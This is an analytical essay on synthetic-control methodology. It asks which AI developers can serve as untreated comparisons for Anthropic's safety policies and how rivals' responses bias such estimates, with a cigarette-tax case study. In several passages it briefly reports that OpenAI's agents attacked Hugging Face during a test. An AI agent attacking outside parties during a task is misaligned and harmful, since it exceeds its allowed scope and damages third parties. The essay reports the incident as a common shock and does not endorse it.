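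How long the other rivals remain untreated depends on whether promising at Seoul to write a framework counts as treatment. The promise is weaker than a framework, but a company that has made it may already be hiring people and planning tests. If the promise counts, every signatory is partly treated from May 2024, and the researcher has eight months of clean data after Anthropic's policy. If it doesn't, Meta, xAI and Cohere stay usable until February 2025.

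The frameworks also vary widely in strength. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, the median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. METR found that Cohere's framework had neither thresholds for dangerous capabilities nor conditions for halting development or deployment. Cohere after February 2025 therefore resembles the states that raised their cigarette taxes a little. Using it as a donor would probably bias the estimated effect towards zero, but not by much. But the scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

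Legislation permanently ends the period in which large developers without a framework could serve as donors. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish one. In Europe, rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and developers can comply by signing a code that requires a framework. These laws also affect the counterfactual, because even without its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to write a framework by 2026.

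### The rivals' own shocks

OpenAI's worst shock came two months after Anthropic's policy. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had returned and most of the directors who dismissed him had left the board. The crisis grew out of OpenAI's unusual structure, in which a non-profit board controlled the company, so there is little reason to think it would have happened at Anthropic.

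As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI had a weight of 0.4 and the crisis lowered its share of finished safety tests by 20 percentage points, the blend would fall by 8 points, and Anthropic's policy would appear to raise the share by 8 points more than it did. The policy's effect could also be understated, since a new board under public scrutiny might have insisted on more testing. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework a month after the crisis, which makes it very hard to separate the effects of the two.

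Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The Associated Press reported a further pause in September. These pauses are less clearly specific to OpenAI, because Anthropic wrote in August that it too had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A study of the 2023 policy can end its data before the pauses, but a study of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite can't avoid them this way, because they came only months after the treatment.

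The other large developers had upheavals too:

- Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. Any record of Google DeepMind from before then describes two organizations.
- Meta reorganized its AI work in mid-2025. It spent about 14 billion dollars on a stake in Scale AI, a data company, and hired that company's chief executive to run a new laboratory.
- xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025.
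- DeepSeek and Alibaba lost legal access to more of Nvidia's advanced chips in October 2023, when the United States tightened its export rules. Alibaba cancelled a planned spin-off of its cloud business the next month and blamed the rules.

If every upheaval disqualified a developer, no donors would be left, so the researcher has to ask which upheavals could have affected the outcome under study. The export rules matter for the time between major releases, since a developer short of chips trains more slowly. They matter less for the share of safety tests finished before release, although a chip shortage might also lead a company to cut back on testing. Google's merger matters mainly because it makes the pre-period unreliable. Mistral and Cohere have no comparably large shock on record between 2023 and 2025.

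### Size, ownership and business model

Donors should resemble Anthropic as it was before the treatment, so later safety grades are a poor basis for excluding companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic has the highest overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all fail, with Mistral last. These grades describe conduct almost three years after the 2023 policy. If the policy worked, such a gap would be expected, and excluding the low-scoring companies would remove part of the effect from the estimate.

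OpenAI is the closest match on traits that predate the policy. Like Anthropic, it sells subscriptions and access to its models, depends on outside investors, and began with a safety mission. It started in 2015 as a non-profit meant to benefit humanity. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did.

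Google DeepMind builds models similar to Anthropic's, but its parent company earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it can afford to release a model late. Meta also earns most of its revenue from advertising, and for most of this period it published its models' weights, the numbers needed to run them. A developer that publishes weights cannot withdraw a model or add safeguards afterwards, so releasing a model is a different decision for it than for Anthropic. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have also published weights. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba's main businesses are online shopping and cloud computing.

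Whether a developer is close enough in size to serve as a donor can depend on the date. *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (The Star, May 2026) describes Mistral as smaller than its American rivals in adoption and revenue. Cohere is also smaller, but the gap was much narrower in mid-2023, when Anthropic wrote its policy. Investors reportedly valued Cohere at about $2 billion then, half of Anthropic's $4 billion. By September 2025, Cohere was valued at about $7 billion, roughly a twenty-sixth of Anthropic's $183 billion. Cohere is therefore a reasonable donor for the 2023 policy but a poor one for the 2026 rewrite.

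A researcher could still match Anthropic's size in 2026 with a weighted average that gives Google a small weight and Mistral a large one. That comparison would be prone to interpolation bias because neither company faces Anthropic's choices. Google can finance its models from search advertising, and Mistral doesn't have the money to train the largest ones.

A donor must also have existed before the treatment, because the West German study assumes that the researcher observes every unit on the same dates. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek all started in 2023. Mistral released its first model in September, the same month as Anthropic's policy, and the other two released theirs in November. None of the three has earlier releases to match against Anthropic's, even if it satisfies all of Abadie's rules.

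### How the answer changes with the treatment

A rival's safety framework disqualifies it as a donor only if the treatment is adopting a framework. Other treatments give different pools, and the difference can be large even when the treatment is a single clause of a framework, such as a written commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. METR found such commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta but not at xAI or Cohere, so xAI and Cohere could return to the pool for that treatment, although their Seoul promises come close to the same commitment.

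Another possible treatment is Anthropic's decision to make one executive responsible for carrying out its policy. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated risk executive in all twelve frameworks and found something similar only in Anthropic's, so no rival adopted this treatment as far as the documents show. Anthropic created the post at around the same time as its policy, so a comparison with companies that had neither would mix the effects of the two. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had a framework but no such executive, which makes them better donors for this treatment than Mistral.

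For Anthropic's move to frontier releases in March 2024, the rule excludes OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two companies that people most want to compare with it. Both were already competing at the frontier, so Mistral and Cohere are better guides to what Anthropic would have done as a follower.

The February 2026 rewrite, which made a pause depend partly on competitors, also makes it harder to use OpenAI as a donor. In April 2025, OpenAI had added a clause that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so it was partly treated before Anthropic was. The treatment also kept changing after the rewrite. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions of Anthropic's policy, two of them from April 2026.

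### Which developers remain

The table applies the rules to Anthropic's 2023 policy.

| Developer | Published a framework | Large shock of its own | Resembled Anthropic in 2023 | Usable as a donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Board crisis, November 2023 | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Merger, April 2023 | Partly | No |
| Meta | February 2025 | Reorganization, mid-2025 | No | No |
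| xAI | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | Merger with X, March 2025 | Partly, but had no model yet | No |
| Mistral | Not by December 2025 | None on record | Partly, but only just had a model | Yes, but without a pre-period |
| DeepSeek | Not by December 2025 | Chip export rules, October 2023 | No | No |
| Alibaba | Not by December 2025 | Chip export rules, October 2023 | No | No |
| Cohere | February 2025, very weak | None on record | Yes | Until February 2025 |

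Several of these judgments are debatable. A researcher who thinks chip supply doesn't affect safety testing could decide that the shock doesn't disqualify DeepSeek and Alibaba, but both would still fail on similarity. Google DeepMind might serve as a donor for the eight months before it introduced its own framework, if the researcher accepts a pre-period that begins with the merger in April 2023.

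Before accounting for spillovers, only Mistral and Cohere remain of the eight developers for the 2023 policy, and only Cohere has a record from before the treatment, so the synthetic control would just be Cohere. For the risk executive, the pool also includes Google DeepMind, which brings it to three, or four if the researcher overlooks OpenAI's board crisis.

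## Whether rivals responded to the lab

Cohere and Mistral pass the usual rules for choosing donors, but a company can do so and still have changed its behaviour because of Anthropic. That would make it a contaminated donor, whose record no longer shows what it would have done without the treatment. A pure donor is one that no spillover has reached. It is hard to tell which rivals are pure, because a rival that starts to act more like Anthropic may be reacting to Anthropic or to something that affected both companies, or it may have changed at about the same time for its own reasons.

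### Common shocks, spillovers and coincidences

Adding a spillover to the factor model gives a rival's outcome after the treatment:

$$Y_{jt}(1) = \underbrace{\delta_t + \theta_t Z_j + \lambda_t \mu_j}_{\text{common shocks}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_{jt}}_{\text{coincidence}} + \underbrace{\alpha_{jt}}_{\text{spillover}}$$

The researcher sees only the total change in a rival's behavior, not how much each cause contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI finishes 12 percentage points more of its safety tests before release in the year after Anthropic adopts a policy. Common shocks might explain all 12 points, or they might explain 4, with chance explaining 2 and Anthropic's influence the other 6. A synthetic control can handle the first case if the shocks affect the weighted comparison group about as much as they affect Anthropic. In the second case, the comparison group's data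 include 6 points of OpenAI's increase that Anthropic itself caused.

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 alarmed Google and sent investors looking for other AI developers, but it may have been partly a response to Anthropic. The Atlantic reported a year later that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had helped push OpenAI to launch when it did. If so, the launch is partly a spillover in a study of Anthropic's founding. It is still a common shock in a study of the 2023 policy, because it came almost ten months before the policy. A change in chip supply can also be a common shock or a spillover. An export rule affects developers from outside, while a very large order from Anthropic can leave fewer chips for its rivals.

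Several kinds of evidence help separate the explanations. Dates can rule out copying if the rival acted before Anthropic had done or announced the same thing. A common shock is unlikely if a rival adopts an odd feature of Anthropic's policy that no government or outside group had asked for. Internal messages from the time of the decision would be better evidence, but they become public mostly through leaks and lawsuits. Public statements are weaker evidence because companies like to look like leaders and seldom credit a competitor.

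A researcher can also compare rivals that were more exposed to Anthropic with rivals that were less exposed. Suppose company A competes with Anthropic for most of its recruits and company B for almost none, and that after Anthropic's policy A improves by 12 points and B by 5. If the common shocks hit both equally and Anthropic had no effect on B, the spillover on A is 7 points. If Anthropic did affect B, 7 points is only the difference between the two spillovers. Equal shocks is the weak assumption, because the companies that compete most closely with Anthropic are also the ones governments watch most closely.

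### The pledge to admit outside evaluators

The clearest apparent case of imitation began on 12 September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company. The evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In less than a day, Sam Altman replied that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

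Altman replied so quickly, and in such closely matching terms, that it is hard to believe he would have made this pledge on that day without Anthropic. It is less clear whether he would have made a similar one later. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". OpenAI had good reason to discuss it, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei gives the same attack as one of his two reasons for writing, and says every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. The attack was therefore a common shock, and it probably affected OpenAI most.

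The two companies then did different things. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

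OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research got a team of six inside the company for four months, and Transluce got six weeks. METR's first task covers a single large training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the main job Amodei had proposed for them. He quotes Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired. Balesni watched outside auditors bargain over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations after Altman's public promise.

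OpenAI wrote, without crediting Anthropic, that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI that same week over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. OpenAI also says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and METR had already examined several developers' internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

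So Anthropic very probably caused the pledge, but the accord, the lawsuit and the attack could explain most of the access that followed. Anthropic may also have influenced the accord, which the companies signed 17 days after Amodei's essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) notes that the accord recommends similar steps, though he doesn't claim to have caused it. If his earlier essay did shape the accord, some of what looks like a common shock is a spillover from Anthropic through the White House.

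A lab can also affect its rivals through the laws it lobbies for. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long argued for mandatory risk assessments. If Anthropic's lobbying helped to pass a law requiring them, the law's effects are partly effects of founding Anthropic, even though a researcher would naturally treat the law as a common shock because it applies to every developer at once. Nobody has measured how much the lobbying mattered, and several governments were considering such rules for their own reasons.

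### Safety frameworks and recruits

Evidence that rivals copied Anthropic's safety framework is weaker. In a statement about the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic called its 2023 policy "the first policy of its kind". It may have prompted the other policies, or Anthropic may have been the quickest to respond to something that affected every lab. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy and promoted it to other developers. The British government had also requested such policies for the November 2023 summit, and OpenAI announced the week before the summit that it was writing one.

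Altman's account doesn't settle whether OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *'No Reason Any Of Us Should Come To Work If...'* quotes him as saying in September 2026 that "companies like ours" had developed things like Responsible Scaling Policies and Preparedness Frameworks years earlier. His wording suggests that the labs developed them independently, but he would have had little reason to credit Anthropic even if OpenAI had copied it.

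Amodei's November essay describes how a responsible practice might spread to other companies. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

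This mechanism is believable, and researchers who change jobs can also carry practices with them. But Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim, and he names no practice, rival or date when making it. If he is right, the companies competing hardest for Anthropic's recruits should respond first, which outsiders could check. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish frameworks well before Meta, xAI and Cohere, but they were also among the developers under the most pressure from governments, so either recruitment or government pressure could explain the order of adoption. Records of job offers, refusals and the reasons candidates gave would be much better evidence, and the companies presumably have some of them.

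### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to respond to a rival's careless release by relaxing its own requirements. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

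The clause comes close to explicitly contradicting the no-interference assumption. However, a release by Anthropic could trigger it only if the release was careless, so the clause can spread bad conduct from one lab to another but has no bearing on whether OpenAI copies good conduct.

A rival's response could matter to an estimate of the effect of Anthropic's good conduct even if it never happened. For example, without its safety policies, Anthropic might have released a dangerous system in 2025, and OpenAI might have relaxed its requirements in response. If so, the policies kept OpenAI's safeguards in place, but the data would show no change, and a researcher who looked only for visible reactions would miss the effect.

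Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also refers to competitors, in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" that first appeared in the February rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that Anthropic's main justification for the rewrite was a collective action problem, in which a lab that slows down alone falls behind less responsible ones. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Earlier versions of the policy had also allowed Anthropic to weaken key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

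This is good evidence that rivals influence Anthropic, but the no-interference assumption is about influence in the other direction. Let *d* be the direct effect of a treatment on Anthropic, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be how strongly Anthropic follows a rival and the rival follows Anthropic. The total changes in the two companies' conduct are then

$$\Delta_1 = d + b_1 \Delta_2, \qquad \Delta_2 = b_2 \Delta_1$$

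and solving the two equations together gives

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{d}{1 - b_1 b_2}, \qquad \Delta_2 = \frac{b_2 d}{1 - b_1 b_2}$$

Suppose *d* = 10 and $b_1$ = 0.5. If the rival ignores Anthropic ($b_2$ = 0), Anthropic changes by 10 points and the rival doesn't change, however strongly Anthropic responds to it. If $b_2$ = 0.4, the rival changes by 5 points, and Anthropic's response to that brings its own total increase to 12.5 points. Anthropic's dependence on its rivals therefore doesn't contaminate the control group by itself, but it amplifies any contamination that the rivals' responses cause.

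### Release dates

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, within an hour of each other. Transformer's *Going in blind* describes both as having credible claims to be the best model in the world. The close timing does not prove a race, because large models take months to build and neither company can have developed its model in response to the other's launch that day. At most, one moved its launch by a few days or hours after learning of the other's plans.

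The timing could also be a coincidence. Suppose two labs each make ten notable releases a year, on working days chosen independently. That gives 100 pairs of releases, each with a 1 in 250 chance of sharing a day, so the labs should share 0.4 release days a year on average. The chance of at least one shared day in a given year is about one in three. Eight such developers form 28 pairs, which would produce about 11 shared days a year. These two launches were only an hour apart, which makes coincidence less likely, but not by much if both companies usually launch at the same time of day.

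Transformer also found that both companies had released their models without being able to rule out some dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's new model had reached the top of the company's cyber tests, and the company relied on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could replace a junior researcher. Transformer attributes this uncertainty to the models improving faster than the tests, which would have been a problem for both companies even if they had not been rivals.

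A better study would use every release date and compare how often OpenAI releases a model in the week after an Anthropic release with how often it does so in other weeks. If OpenAI releases models more often after Anthropic releases, that would suggest the launch dates are connected, although both companies might be reacting to Google. To study the pace of development, the researcher would also need to know when each lab started training and how long it spent on safety tests, because launch dates alone don't show whether a lab cut its testing short or had a finished model waiting.

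The evidence that competition can change OpenAI's plans is firmer. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo. He postponed work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse so that staff could improve ChatGPT. According to Mediafax's *ChatGPT în Criză*, a Romanian report on the memo, his main worry was Google. Its new Gemini model had beaten OpenAI's on industry benchmarks, and Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. Anthropic's growing popularity with business customers also put pressure on OpenAI.

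The memo shows that OpenAI responds quickly to strong competitors. It is much weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence, because Google's success might have led to the same memo even if Anthropic had not existed. The changes Altman announced also did not include any cut in safety testing.

In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic can pull other companies upward more strongly when it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He doesn't say by how much. This admission is more credible because, unlike his claim about recruits, it goes against his company's interest.

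### The case that Claude 3 changed little

When Anthropic moved to the frontier with Claude 3 in March 2024, some people in AI safety circles feared that OpenAI would rush its next model. Others replied that this was unlikely, because Claude 3 was only slightly better than existing models and Google had already published strong results for Gemini Ultra. OpenAI also needed its next model to be better than Claude 3, so it had little to gain from cutting training short. Any time it saved would have had to come from elsewhere, such as safety testing or user trials.

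That last step makes the argument less reassuring. If OpenAI had wanted to release a few months early, it could have saved some of the time by shortening safety testing, so even a small effect on pace might have had a larger effect on safety. The people who made the argument conceded this. They also thought a much larger lead for Anthropic could have changed OpenAI's plans, so the argument applies to Claude 3 but not to every later release.

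Later releases fit the argument reasonably well. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3, so it evidently did not rush out a successor to GPT-4 within weeks. GPT-5 might still have taken longer without Claude 3, and nobody outside OpenAI has a good estimate of how long it would have taken.

The similar reply about newcomers is that xAI would probably have started after ChatGPT even without Anthropic. That doesn't show that Anthropic had no effect on xAI's later behavior, because xAI could still adjust its prices and release dates in response to Anthropic's.

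### A contract that moved from one lab to another

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop restrictions that barred the US Department of Defense from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks.

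OpenAI's new agreement with the department is probably the most direct spillover, because the department still wanted a supplier after it broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's share of this work rose as Anthropic's fell. OpenAI would have had some military business anyway, since both companies, along with Google and xAI, had held contracts with the department since July 2025. But the timing of the new agreement is very hard to explain without the dispute.

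Anthropic's refusal could have either weakened or strengthened OpenAI's standards. OpenAI took on work that Anthropic had turned down, which looks like a move away from Anthropic's standards. However, Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, terms that resemble what Anthropic had asked for. OpenAI added more explicit limits on surveillance a few days later, after heavy criticism. If Anthropic's refusal made such limits a public issue, OpenAI may have ended up with a stricter contract than it would otherwise have signed.

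The dispute also complicates any study of Anthropic's rewritten safety policy, which came out on 24 February. OpenAI's new agreement followed three days later, so even if the rewrite had no effect on OpenAI, a separate decision by Anthropic had changed OpenAI's business in the same week.

### Shared investors and suppliers

Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and supplies it with computing power. Google's stake was 14 percent, according to court documents reported in March 2025, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, agreed in November 2025 to sell OpenAI $38 billion of cloud computing. The same month, Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime backer, promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

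Such ties let an event at one company affect another without imitation. When Anthropic grows, Google's stake gains value and its cloud business earns more, which could pay for more research at Google DeepMind. Google also has to divide its chips between the two, so during a shortage, chips that go to Anthropic aren't available to DeepMind. Over several years, Anthropic's orders might instead increase the supply of chips by paying for more factories and data centres. We can't tell from these deals which effect is larger, or whether either changes how much safety testing anyone does.

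Investors could also spread practices. Amazon, for instance, could ask OpenAI for the security measures it had seen at Anthropic. This is speculation, but a shareholder or cloud provider with access to both companies is better placed than almost anyone else to make such a request.

### Whether any developer is a pure donor

The table grades each channel by how strong the evidence is that Anthropic influenced its rivals through it. A channel is documented if the record shows a rival reacting to Anthropic in particular. It is plausible if there is a believable mechanism and some evidence, but other explanations fit about as well. All other channels are unproven.

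| Channel | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge to admit outside evaluators | Altman's reply on the day of Anthropic's pledge | Documented |
| Access that evaluators actually received | OpenAI's narrower agreements, which it linked to the White House accord | Plausible |
| Safety frameworks | Order of adoption, and Amodei's account of recruits | Plausible |
| Relaxed safeguards under a competitor clause | OpenAI's written rule, which no particular release by Anthropic is known to have triggered | Unproven |
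| Faster development | OpenAI's "code red", mainly about Google, and Amodei's admission | Plausible |
| Choice of launch day | Two releases within an hour in February 2026 | Unproven |
| Refused contracts | OpenAI's defence agreement hours after the break with Anthropic | Documented |
| Shared investors and suppliers | Stakes and computing deals, without evidence of changed conduct | Unproven |
| Lobbying for laws | Anthropic's public support for regulation | Unproven |

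Both documented channels lead to OpenAI, and both date from 2026. They rule out OpenAI as a pure donor for the treatments behind them, but they don't prove that Anthropic's 2023 policy affected OpenAI. A researcher has to judge a donor's purity separately for each treatment, outcome and period. If the sceptics are right, OpenAI might be nearly pure for the effect of Claude 3 on release dates, though it is unsuitable as a donor for that treatment for other reasons.

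Google DeepMind is hard to defend as a pure donor for anything that affects Anthropic's growth, because its parent company owns part of Anthropic. Meta and xAI recruit from the same small group of researchers, so Amodei's mechanism could affect them too. Mistral looks more independent, but The Star reported in May 2026 that the company was developing a model for banks that had no access to Anthropic's Mythos. That response to a gap Anthropic left in the market came too late to affect a study of 2023 or 2024.

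Chinese developers aren't clean controls either, despite their distance from Anthropic. Amodei wants the United States to keep its restrictions on chip exports. If Anthropic's support for them has any effect, it changes how much computing power DeepSeek and Alibaba can buy. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek of training on Claude's answers. If that is true, part of DeepSeek's progress depends directly on Anthropic's. These channels matter more for the pace of development than for safety testing.

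No frontier developer can be called a pure donor for every purpose. The best candidate for the 2023 policy is Cohere in the eight months before it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. It competed little with Anthropic directly at the frontier, had no framework of its own, and is not involved in any of the documented responses. But like Anthropic, Cohere sold language models to businesses, and it attracted far less press attention than OpenAI. If its managers had read Anthropic's policy in September 2023 and quietly decided to run a few more tests, there might be no public record.

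## What affected donors do to the estimate

If Cohere quietly ran a few more safety tests because of Anthropic's policy, a study with Cohere as its only donor would be wrong by the size of that response. With several donors, the error depends on how strongly each one responded and how much weight it has. Abadie's definition of a donor pool excludes affected donors, but researchers rarely know which donors those are.

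### The bias formula

The estimate subtracts the donors' weighted outcomes, which include any spillovers: $Y_j(1) = Y_j(0) + \alpha_j$. Substituting this into the estimate gives

$$\hat{\alpha}_1 = \underbrace{Y_1(1) - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_j(0)}_{\text{estimate with unaffected donors}} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j \alpha_j$$

If the blend would have matched the lab in a world without the treatment, the first part is the true effect. The rest is the error:

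$$\text{bias} = -\sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j \alpha_j$$

So the error in the estimate is the negative of the sum of each donor's weight times its spillover. Cao and Dowd give this formula. *Identification and Bayesian Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (Sakaguchi and Tagawa, 2026) gives the same term before presenting a different model to remove it.

In this invented example, a lab adopts a policy and three rivals serve as donors. The scores come from an imaginary index of safety testing.

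| Donor | Weight | Score without the policy | Spillover | Observed score | Weight times spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 0.5 | 60 | +10 | 70 | +5 |
| Rival B | 0.3 | 45 | −5 | 40 | −1.5 |
| Rival C | 0.2 | 32.5 | 0 | 32.5 | 0 |
| Blend | 1 | 50 | | 53.5 | +3.5 |

The lab scores 65 with the policy and would have scored 50 without it, so the true effect is 15. The weighted blend of donor labs scores 53.5, so the researcher reports an effect of 11.5. The estimate is too low because the weighted sum of the policy's effects on the donors is positive. If that sum were negative, the estimate would be too high.

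Pre-period fit can't reveal this error, because the spillovers start only after the treatment. The blend could match the lab perfectly for years and still be off by 3.5 points afterwards. A longer pre-period doesn't reduce the error, because $T_0$ doesn't appear in this formula.

### Why close rivals get the most weight

A simple average of the three rivals would have absorbed 1.7 points of spillover instead of the blend's 3.5, although it would have been a worse match for the lab to begin with. The blend absorbs more because it puts half its weight on the rival that responded most. That could happen by chance, but it is also more likely because the method gives weight to units that move with the treated unit, and the connections that make two units move together can also carry a spillover from one to the other.

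Cao and Dowd show this in a simulation with ten units scattered over a map. One unit receives a treatment with a true effect of 5, and the spillover on the others shrinks with distance, from 3 at the nearest donor. They vary how much a unit's location determines its response to common shocks. When location doesn't matter, the two nearest donors together get 24 percent of the weight on average. When it matters most, they get 73 percent, while the share of the three farthest donors falls from 34 percent to 4 percent. Putting these average weights into the bias formula gives an error of about −1.2 in the first case and −2.2 in the second.

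The simulation assumes that spillovers are largest between neighbours, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens in practice. But Austria, which has a weight of 0.42 in the synthetic West Germany, looks like a real case. If reunification cost Austrians 100 dollars per head, the synthetic figure would be 42 dollars too low, and the estimated cost to West Germans would be 42 dollars too small. The same loss in the Netherlands, which has a weight of 0.09, would shift the estimate by only 9 dollars. Cao and Dowd list a later study of reunification, by Di Stefano and Mellace, that treats Austria as the only potentially affected donor.

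A rival company may also copy the treated lab, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with countries. Suppose one rival starts at the same level as the lab and immediately copies every change in its safety testing. It would match the lab on every date in the pre-period, so the search would give it a weight of one. After the treatment, it would also copy any changes the policy caused, so the estimated effect would be zero however much the policy achieved. If the rival needed a year to catch up, the estimated effect would appear for a year and then vanish, and a researcher might conclude that the policy's effect had worn off.

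No lab copies another this faithfully, but partial copying would be hard to detect. A donor that partly copied the lab would match it closely, but so would a similar company facing the same shocks. Researchers normally treat a close match as a reason to trust a donor. OpenAI is the rival most like Anthropic and has the best-documented reactions to it, so it might well have received a large weight if it had been eligible.

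### California's cigarette tax

Probably the best-studied case of a contaminated donor comes from California's 1988 tobacco law, which added 25 cents to the price of a pack of cigarettes from 1989. Smokers could avoid the increase by shopping in Nevada, Arizona or Oregon, and Nevada had a large weight in the original synthetic California.

Cao and Dowd reanalysed annual cigarette sales per head in the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 2000. They fitted the weights to sales from 1970 to 1988, then allowed sales in 13 places to depart from their usual pattern by amounts that could vary by place and year. These were California's three neighbours and ten places farther away with their own tobacco policies. They assumed that the law did not affect the remaining 37 states, and used this assumption to estimate the effects on California and the 13 places together. The next table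 compares their results, in packs per head, with those of a standard synthetic control that treats Nevada as an ordinary donor.

| Year | Spillover into Nevada | Effect in California, standard method | Effect in California, allowing for spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | +14.97 | −5.78 | +0.08 |
| 1990 | +26.87 | −4.30 | +3.72 |
| 1991 | +3.83 | −7.33 | −3.76 |
| 1993 | −5.12 | −8.85 | −7.61 |
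| 1999 | −1.46 | −18.67 | −18.96 |

In the standard estimate, the law reduced smoking immediately. When the estimate allows for spillovers, the effects for 1989 and 1990 are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Cao and Dowd think this fits what we know about addiction, since smokers rarely quit as soon as the price rises. The estimates for later years barely change, and by 1999 both methods put the reduction at almost 19 packs. Allowing for spillovers therefore changes the estimate of how quickly the law worked much more than it changes the conclusion that the law reduced smoking.

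Nevada explains only part of the difference. When Cao and Dowd added it to the pool of 37 pure donors and refitted the weights, the estimate for 1990 fell by 5.12 packs. The bias formula gives about the same figure for a spillover of 26.87 and a weight of one fifth, although refitting also changes the other weights. The estimate for 1989 fell by only 1.47 packs, but the two methods differ by almost 6 packs that year, so most of that gap must come from other differences in how they combine the states.

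The spillover estimates are also less certain than the table suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval for Nevada in 1990 runs from about 14 to 40 packs. When the researchers dropped the ten distant places with their own policies, Nevada's peak rose to 38.20. Arizona's estimate for 1990 went from −11.24 to +4.78, so we can't really tell from the data whether Arizona sold more cigarettes or fewer because of the law. Sales in Nevada and Oregon rise in both versions, as we would expect if Californians were shopping there.

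Sakaguchi and Tagawa studied the same law and found a negative spillover in Nevada and a larger effect in California than the standard method gives. Their model assumes that each state's sales depend on sales in the states it borders, and that the strength of this link is the same everywhere. Using the years before the law, they estimate that strength at about 0.19. Because this number is positive, a fall in Californian sales can only lower Nevada's sales in the model. The number would have to be negative for the model to show Nevada selling more to visiting Californians. The positive link before 1989 may just reflect neighbouring states responding to the same trends, so Cao and Dowd, who estimate the sign from the years after the tax, are probably closer to the truth about Nevada.

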